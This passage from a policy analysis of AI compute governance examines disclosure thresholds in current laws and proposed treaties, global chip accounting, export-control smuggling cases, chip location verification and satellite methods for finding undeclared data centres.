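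The disclosures also leave out narrow models. In one example from the guidelines, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to simulate weather or physical systems is out of scope because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks. By the same reasoning, a model that only identifies vehicles in satellite images would be out of scope, however much computation was used to train it. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The uses a verifier may care about most are therefore among the least likely to appear in a notification.

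### Company revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report on those assessments when they release a new model.

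All developers above the compute threshold must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The frameworks and release reports are public, although companies may remove trade secrets and security details. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but California has no inspectorate to check any of these documents. The law protects employees who report dangers, so the state is most likely to learn of a false report from someone inside the company.

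SB 53 also covers models that a company does not sell. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months by default. This duty is more relevant to a verifier worried about private training than anything a developer must publish at release. But the summary is about the model's risks, and it need not include the number or location of the chips.

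New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law as amended from the original bill. It uses the same two thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork and is easy to check against audited accounts, but it is a poor guide to dangerous computing. A well-funded start-up can spend a billion dollars on chips before it earns anything, and a government laboratory may have no commercial revenue. A cloud company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under California's SB 53 if it only rents out its chips, because those duties fall on the model's developer.

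### Electricity

European energy law comes closest to a register of data centres. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and its 2024 supplementing regulation, the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year to a European database. The report includes the site's location, floor area, installed power, energy and water use, waste heat and data traffic.

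The European threshold of 500 kilowatts is low. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a ratio of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, and at that ratio 500 kilowatts would supply about 500 chips. A site with a tenth of the computing power needed to trigger the old American cluster rule would be at 20 times the European threshold.

However, the regulation is meant to save energy, and it does not require operators to report how many AI accelerators a site holds or what they are used for. A 10-megawatt site might train language models or store personal photos. Data centres used exclusively for defence or civil protection are exempt. A commercial site with one military customer would probably still have to report, but its entry would not identify the customer.

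The public sees only national and EU-wide totals, because the regulation treats figures for individual sites as commercially confidential. European regulators can see each site's entry, while outside researchers have to reconstruct the same information from permits and satellite images. A utility's meter readings would make it hard for an operator to falsify its energy figure by much.

### Chinese filings and computing networks

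China's 2023 rules on generative AI have no compute threshold either. Companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules don't cover an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a private training run would produce no filing, however large it was.

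Chinese policy on computing infrastructure could lead operators to disclose more. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to connect the country's public computing resources, with common standards and identifiers so that users could find and rent spare capacity. If the system worked, the ministry would have detailed information about the participating sites, perhaps better than anything available to a Western regulator. But the system's purpose is to sell computing time, and an operator that wanted to hide a cluster would have little reason to join.

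### Thresholds in proposed international agreements

Proposals for international agreements mostly go much further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found four that specify thresholds:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues
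- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre

The other four concentrate on methods of verification and leave the numbers open. The table converts speeds to H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

| Proposal | Training: monitored or licensed above | Training: prohibited above | Cluster: monitored or licensed above | Cluster: prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | None given |
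| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however much computation it uses.

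The limits on training differ by a factor of 1,000, which reflects a disagreement about which models are dangerous. LLaMA-2-70B, an ordinary open model from 2023, took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just below the threshold of the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be far above that threshold but would need only a licence under the 10^27 limits.

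At 40% utilisation, the fastest cluster that Aguirre's speed limit would allow could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days, so his two limits roughly match. The fastest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would allow would take almost eight years. It could perform only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in one year, so the speed limit is the real constraint in their proposal.

A threshold of 16 H100s, the number in two standard servers, is this low because the limits on training are low. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, although they would need about five years to reach 10^24. If the aim is to know about every training run above 10^22 FLOP, small clusters can't be exempt. The drawback is that monitoring would cover all the American universities with 100 to 300 H100s, along with thousands of businesses that have done nothing unusual.

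Koopmanschap and Barten expect the threshold for dangerous models to fall over time as algorithms improve, which would push any agreement towards lower thresholds. They argue that this raises the cost of monitoring because more people own enough chips to break the rules, though it does not make a known chip much harder to monitor.

### One site under each rule

Suppose an American cloud company with $2 billion in annual revenue runs a 50-megawatt data centre in Ireland. At the ratio above, the data centre holds about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Customers use 30,000 of them, and the company trains a language model on the other 20,000 for 60 days. It keeps the model for its own staff and does not disclose it. At 40% utilisation, the training run uses about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

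| Rule | What the authorities would learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, clusters (rescinded) | Probably nothing, since the site's 16-bit speed is 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | The site and the run |
| Order 14110, models (rescinded) | Nothing, since the run is below 10^26 FLOP | The site and the run |
| EU AI Act | Possibly nothing while the model stays internal. If the company plans to sell it in the EU, the FLOP total and how the company calculated it | The site, the number of chips and the customers |
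| EU energy reporting | The site's location, installed power and energy use | The chips, the run and the customers |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing, since the run is below 10^26 FLOP | The site and the run |

The first row depends on numerical precision, which neither the order nor the proposed rule specified. Both referred only to "integer or floating-point operations". With 8-bit numbers, the same chips are about twice as fast, which puts the site almost exactly at 10^20. The company's lawyers and the Commerce Department could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same hardware.

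Even the energy report, the most revealing of the disclosures, would not reveal the run. Twenty thousand chips drawing 20 megawatts for 60 days use about 29 gigawatt-hours. A 50-megawatt site uses about 307 gigawatt-hours a year if it averages 70% of its capacity, and between 263 and 350 over the ordinary range of 60–80%. The gap between those two figures is about three times the energy used by the run. The run would also add less than 29 gigawatt-hours to the site's annual total, since the chips would have used some of that electricity anyway.

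An upgrade would be equally hard to see. Newer chips do more arithmetic for the same electricity, so the company could replace its H100s, double the site's computing power and report the same number of megawatts as the year before.

If the company continued the run for 145 days, it would reach 10^26 FLOP, and California's duties would apply, assuming that the state has jurisdiction over the company. The company would then owe California a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use. If it stayed silent, it would be choosing to break the law, perhaps with several hundred employees who knew about it, rather than simply having nothing to report.

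If a customer trains the model on rented chips, the duties on models fall on the customer instead of the cloud company. The cloud company still reports its electricity use but may know nothing about the training run. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers address this problem, but a disclosure law aimed at developers does not.

The international proposals would easily cover the site, though no state has adopted any of their limits. Scher and colleagues would monitor it from the start, and the run would pass their 10^24 limit after about 35 hours. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also prohibit the run. The site would be illegal as a single cluster under the limits of Miotti and colleagues, while Aguirre would license both the site and the run.

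### The case for reporting on infrastructure

The gaps arise because current rules collect information about developers' models and buildings' electricity use, but don't require anyone to connect the two. A wider rule could require the operator of any large site to report the site's location and installed power, the number and type of its accelerators, how they are networked and what share is rented out.

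The main benefit would be that a regulator could check the figures against one another. If the operator of the Irish site declared 10,000 accelerators, those would account for about 10 of its 50 megawatts, and the regulator could ask what uses the other 40. The explanation might be innocent, such as a hall full of ordinary servers, but the operator would have to give it. At present, an analyst who notices the same gap can only guess at the cause.

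Baker and colleagues base their entire verification scheme on such declarations, although they note that a state that breaks the rules may refuse to cooperate. An agreement could treat that refusal as a violation in itself, as in nuclear inspections. An operator could still make a false declaration, but it would have to keep its story consistent with its electricity bills, chip purchases and staff.

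One argument for reporting is that a regulator needs to know which large clusters exist before it can decide which to examine. When it proposed the American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued more broadly that the information was vital for ensuring that AI is safe, can withstand cyberattacks and is hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. The narrower argument is better, because a quarterly report sent by email cannot make a model safe.

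Companies have reasonable objections, starting with trade secrecy. Competitors who know the number of chips at a site can work out how fast a company can train its next model, and a list of training runs planned for the next six months is close to a product schedule. The bureau itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Confidential reporting helps keep the information from competitors, but the regulator's database becomes an attractive target for hackers and foreign intelligence services. The database also gives the government a detailed view of an entire industry. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power.

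Physical security is a more recent worry. Since the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, it is hard to dismiss the risk that attackers could use a list of sites to choose targets. But the locations of large sites are usually known already. A 50-megawatt data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and cooling equipment that is visible by satellite, so leaving its address out of a report would do little to protect it. Details of the power supply, the internal layout and the names of military customers are much more sensitive, but a public register would not need them.

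The reporting burden depends almost entirely on the threshold. The bureau estimated that its rule would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. That is a small burden for a company that spends billions on chips. A lower threshold would cover many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and of 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. At 330 hours each, reporting for all the sites above 0.1 megawatts would take between 3 and 10 million hours a year. Small sites could presumably use a simpler form, but somebody would still have to read the reports, nearly all of which would describe hospitals, banks and web hosts.

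Others object to any use of compute thresholds, including Omaar (2024), who criticised them in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The European Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and the comparison of Covenant-72B with older models supports this. The criticism applies more strongly to rules that restrict a model based on its FLOP total than to rules that only require operators to describe their hardware, since a site's computing power is a fair measure of what the site could do.

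A disclosure rule would meet most of these objections if it applied only to sites of about 10 megawatts or more, gave the regulator full figures, and gave the public only each site's location and approximate size. It would cover perhaps a thousand sites worldwide, and the paperwork would seriously burden few of their owners. It would miss smaller sites, including groups of sites that worked together on one model, unless operators also had to report shared training runs. The regulator would still need a way to verify the number of accelerators each operator declared.

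## Counting AI chips and finding the ones that are missing

A verifier can check an operator's declared number of accelerators against the number that factories have made. The method is stock-taking. The verifier starts with total production and subtracts every chip it can explain:

chips produced − chips installed at known sites − chips in storage or transit − chips retired = unexplained remainder.

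For a single country, the verifier adds imports to any local production, then subtracts exports, destroyed chips and the chips inspectors have found. Suppose a country makes no accelerators and has imported 100,000. Inspectors find 70,000 in data centres and 12,000 in warehouses, customs officers have recorded 8,000 exports, and recyclers have destroyed 4,000 broken chips. That leaves 6,000 unexplained. At 40% utilisation, 6,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 48 days, so the gap deserves an investigation, even though the cause may be a data-entry error at customs.

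Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. A factory's operator knows how many chips it has made because it charges customers for them. Sales records identify the first buyer, but that buyer is often a server manufacturer or a distributor that resells the chip. Verifiers have to visit a site to confirm that chips were installed there, and they depend on honest shipping papers to confirm that chips were moved. Retirement figures are probably the least reliable. An operator with 100,000 chips that writes off 5% a year could remove 5,000 from its accounts annually, whether or not they still work, unless the verifier asks to see the retired chips.

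### Why the first count is feasible

Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced accelerator. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors. It also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

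A verifier can compare the records from these stages. If an accelerator carries eight stacks of memory and the packaging plants report a million finished accelerators, they should have used about eight million stacks. If the memory companies shipped nine million, the extra million would be enough for another 125,000 accelerators. Defects and spare stock might explain the difference, but the verifier would know how many stacks to ask about.

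Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and unlikely in the next few years, because such a plant is too large and complex. If they are right, a verifier that tracked every new chip from the factory would only need to find older chips. Production counts are less reliable for accelerators made in China, where foreign auditors have little access to the factories.

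### What the public figures leave unexplained

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this kind of accounting to the whole world, using Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips.

| Owner | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

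The second and third rows add up to the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of them, leaving "on the order of a million". They reached that figure by judgement rather than calculation, and treat it as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

An upper limit of a million H100-equivalents is not very comforting, because at 40% utilisation they could match the estimated computation used to train Grok 4 in about 15 days. They would need roughly a gigawatt of power, which would be hard to hide at a single site but easier if the chips were spread across a hundred. A cluster of 10,000 chips is only 0.05% of the world total, so a global count would have to be at least that accurate to detect that such a cluster was missing.

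These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's total was roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, so if the units are the same, the stock had grown by about a third by the time of the 20.2 million figure. If it grew by another third and the shares stayed the same, the total would be 27 million and the untraced part 6 million. A total in H100-equivalents can also exceed the number of physical chips, because a newer chip with a single serial number may count as two.

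Most untraced chips probably have an innocent explanation. A bank or small cloud company that buys 200 accelerators has no reason to announce it, and other chips will be with distributors or in storage until a building is finished.

A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has placed only about 15% of the total, or some 3 million chips, in particular data centres. At least 12.7 million therefore have a known owner but no publicly known location. The recorded owner may also be wrong. In the largest alleged smuggling case so far, the paperwork named a real company in Southeast Asia as the user of servers that had gone to China, so a verifier who looked only among the untraced chips would have missed them.

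### Following the chip instead of the building

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips. Because training can be distributed, verifiers may need to find clusters of only 5,000 chips, which a state could probably hide. Each cluster would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would not stand out among the hundreds of larger data centres. Chips also become about 1.6 times more efficient each year, and at that rate the same computing power would need only 1.5 megawatts three years later.

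Data centres are also a crude target for monitoring. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, and some sites ran classified government networks that states would be reluctant to open. Inspectors who gained access would still have to count accelerators. Monitoring the supply chain would mean watching far fewer sites, since fewer than 20 fabrication plants are necessary for AI chips.

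Scher and Thiergart would still monitor both chips and buildings. They think monitoring buildings alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where most operators cooperate. They prefer monitoring chips mainly for agreements between states that expect each other to cheat.

Tracking chips from the factory misses the millions that left before tracking began. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners declare these chips and that inspectors then visit to count them and install cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors could start with existing technology, but they would visit only the declared sites. Finding a building that a state left off its list would still require another method, such as the satellite search that chip tracking was meant to make less important.

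Missing chips become less of a concern in one way as they age, because new production makes them a smaller share of the world's computing power. But Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s would need only about 1,100 two years later, so a forgotten stock of old chips could become more dangerous in absolute terms.

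### Registries and permits

A chip registry would list each accelerator's serial number, owner and address, and the owner would update the entry whenever the chip moved. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one, but no international registry is in force. A registry could be almost exact on the day of an inspection, but afterward its accuracy would depend on owners reporting every move, which smugglers would not do.

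Export permits are the closest existing substitute, but they cover only some chip movements. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. Companies can still import them without one, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Officials therefore have permit records only for chips that leave legally. To work out how many chips should still be in the country, they have to reconstruct imports from customs declarations.

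On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that it would require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. A licence records the buyer and destination, but it doesn't show that the chip stayed there.

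Someone also has to add the records together, because a permit system that assessed each sale separately could miss a large purchase spread across many transactions. Singapore has charged two companies over purchases of 917 servers from one supplier in 41 transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The charges have yet to be proved. If each server held the standard eight AI chips, the purchases totalled more than 7,300 chips, but the average transaction involved about 180, no more than some universities own.

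### Servers staged for inspectors

Chain-of-custody checks track a chip each time it changes hands. An inspector compares invoices, packing lists and serial numbers, then visits the buyer to see the equipment. The Commerce Department already inspects some foreign buyers. A visit can be very accurate if the equipment on display is real.

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with defeating such checks. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the server manufacturer Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro identified itself in a statement quoted in AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The company is not a defendant and said the alleged conduct broke its rules.

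Prosecutors allege that the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Another case helps estimate how many chips that is. Prosecutors in California have charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore. One of his orders was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million in total, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. That is roughly $280,000 per server. At this price, $510 million would buy about 14,500 accelerators, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 20 days. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000, or 0.35% of the world total. Newer servers cost more, so the true numbers may be lower.

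Super Micro's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers when they audited the buyer in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the real machines had already gone to China and that the auditors saw non-working replicas. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* puts the number of replicas in the thousands. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and others allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas.

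An auditor could have made the deception much harder by choosing servers at random, switching them on and obtaining cryptographic proof of each chip's identity. The warehouse was also a clue, because 2,107 servers at $280,000 each would be worth about $590 million, and few businesses leave that much equipment unused. A delayed data centre would be an innocent explanation, which the auditor could check by visiting the building site.

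The Justice Department announced the charges without explaining what first made investigators suspicious. The evidence it describes includes surveillance footage of the relabelling and encrypted messages about quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to mislead the compliance team. In autumn 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a conspiracy, but prosecutors still have to prove the allegations against the other two.

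### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove its own location. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

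Real connections take detours and pass through equipment that adds delay. Ten extra milliseconds widen the circle by 1,000 kilometres, so a chip on a slow connection may look as if it could be in another country even when it is where its owner says it is. A chip is much less likely to look closer than it is, because an operator can slow a signal down but cannot send it faster than physics allows. To allow for links faster than fibre, a verifier can use the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes the circle 50% wider.

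With landmarks nearby, the method should be able to rule out a distant country, but it cannot identify a building. Signal delays for two sites 30 kilometres apart differ by 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation can easily exceed, so it would be hard to tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the border in Johor.

The main weak point is the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on the method. Extracting keys from thousands of well-protected chips would presumably be expensive. A more ordinary problem is that a chip that stops responding may be in China, in storage or broken.

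Older chips are harder to cover. Scher and Thiergart envisage building the mechanism into new chips or adding a second processor beside existing ones. Software may do part of the job. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already estimate where the company's chips are. It runs on the customer's servers and sends telemetry to Nvidia. It estimates location from telemetry and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The first version was voluntary, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator could decline to install it.

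On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States, and promised physical inspections after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who refuse. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 100,000 chips is about 0.5% of the world total.

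The software can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older H100 and H200, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not said how it will verify locations during government audits or when the requirement will begin.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty rather than a condition set by suppliers. Its text has changed repeatedly. A July 2025 draft (House Rules Committee, 2025) accepted several methods, including on-site audits, certification by American companies that kept control of their chips, and delay measurements from a trusted landmark. By June 2026, an amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) began with a government assessment of which mechanisms would work.

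According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders cleared the Act for the annual defence bill in early December 2026. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the bill or released its final text. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued, through an industry group, that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia's announcement weakens that argument, although software that works for cooperative customers may still fail against a state.

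Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location features would give attackers another way in. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, replies that the text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the fear that a foreign government could shut down a customer's data centre, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about attackers, because even software that only reads measurements can have flaws. Landmark checks can at least limit the information involved, since the verifier needs only a signature and a time, not the customer's code or data.

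### Following the money

Payments and shipping records can expose a diversion even when investigators can't inspect the chips. One example is the case of Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman near Houston who has pleaded guilty. Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, and the company was inactive until October 2024. Citing court documents, Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that it bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s over the next eight months. The company's office was empty and its address was false.

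According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. A dormant firm that suddenly spends that much is a good lead, though a newly funded start-up might look similar for a while.

Physical checks then supplied firmer evidence. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In May, an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in related schemes involving that warehouse, though Hsu's guilty plea does not prove those charges. Prosecutors accuse Yuan of helping to recruit inspectors for the mislabelled goods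 and telling them not to reveal that the goods were going to China.

Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China. The US attorney stressed that such chips can help design weapons and operate drones. But KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors did not say what the buyers had done with the chips or whether a foreign government was involved. The case establishes illegal export but not military use, which remains possible.

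Financial investigation needs less new law than chip tracking does, because banks already have to identify their customers. But a bank transfer records only an exact amount and date, not a chip's serial number, and a few intermediaries in different countries can make the payment hard to match to the goods. Trade records are also incomplete. Tom's Hardware reports that the research group C4ADS found only $13.4 million worth of several Nvidia chip models moving along Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, but the American indictments involve far larger sums.

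### An unsettled count in Malaysia

C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose subsidiary Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres. Megaspeed is under investigation in Singapore and the United States over whether restricted chips went on to China, and it denies wrongdoing. Its subsidiary received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in a year, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. Shipping the chips to Malaysia was legal in itself.

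In December 2025, Megaspeed said inspections by the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. But the ministry opened an inquiry with customs in November 2026 and said it had "never cleared" the company. According to CNA, the ministry described its visits as routine monitoring. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that his company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's accelerators.

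Huang's claim would be strong evidence if Nvidia published how it did the count. After the Super Micro case, an outsider would want to know whether the inspectors read serial numbers from working chips or from labels. The power supply at Megaspeed's sites offers a rough cross-check. If the whole $4.6 billion went on servers at $280,000 each, it would have bought about 130,000 accelerators, which need roughly 130 megawatts. If the sites had much less power than that, Megaspeed would have to explain where the other chips were. The company has not disclosed how many chips it has or which models they are, so outsiders cannot complete the calculation.

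Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to make a full inventory. To be convincing, the inventory would have to match each purchase to a working chip, a dead chip or a documented sale. Even a perfect match would not show who had been using the chips, since a customer in China can rent a chip that never leaves Malaysia.

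## Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Missing chips are of little use until someone houses, powers and cools them, so a verifier who cannot trace the chips can look for the building. The search starts with evidence that is easy to gather over a wide area, then moves to evidence that takes more work to gather about a few sites. An analyst finds candidate sites in permits, grid connections and company records, inspects them in satellite images, identifies the cooling equipment and generators, estimates each site's power, and uses that to estimate the number of chips.

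Epoch AI publishes its version of this method. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI usually starts from announcements and news reports, so its record is good evidence of how well the method measures a known site, but weaker evidence of how well it finds one whose owner wants to hide it.

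### Gathering candidates

American data centres leave many records. Their diesel backup generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air-quality permit, which gives at least the number and capacity of the generators. The application may also include the address, the owner's name, blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Tax agreements and contractors' publicity add details. MISO, an American grid operator, has published announcements of new electricity demand, much of it from large data centres.

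The owner's name may not help much, because PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* reports that many projects go ahead under the names of shell companies. But a permit in a shell company's name still lists the generators.

Researchers can sometimes find a data centre when they know only which county it is in. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

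Public records are much sparser in some countries, and a state hiding a military data centre from treaty inspectors would be unlikely to publish the permit. The verifier would then have to start from images, intelligence or a whistleblower.

### Inspecting the images

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite provides free images in which each pixel covers ten metres. An analyst can spot cleared ground and new buildings by comparing images taken a year apart. Counting cooling fans takes pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, and images that sharp usually cost money. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, one set of images covering 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, would cost $1.5 million, so it makes sense to buy them only for places that already look suspicious.

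Comparing images once a year can also be too slow. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*, which relays a satellite investigation by Al Jazeera, describes an AI campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. The site was farmland and a small village in July 2025, and about 15 months later the developer handed over a first phase of nearly 200 megawatts. Yearly images might have shown the construction only once.

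From above, a data centre is a large building with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators:** rows of long boxes beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a grey slab with electrical equipment and cables on top.

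Any of these signs can be missing from an image even when nobody has tried to hide the data centre. Substations in China are often indoors, and so are most water-cooled chillers. A standard Amazon building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power, but for now Epoch's cooling model does not cover these buildings.

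Images can also help establish whether a finished site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. In March 2026 there seemed to be water vapour above some of Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing, so the analysts concluded that Building 4 was not yet fully operational. By 12 May its fans had coloured fringes in the images, which appear when a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Cars were also parked outside, and the analysts counted the building as operational. Spinning fans are good evidence that the cooling was running that day, but they don't show how hard the chips were working.

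### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can support. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

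IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the whole site's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

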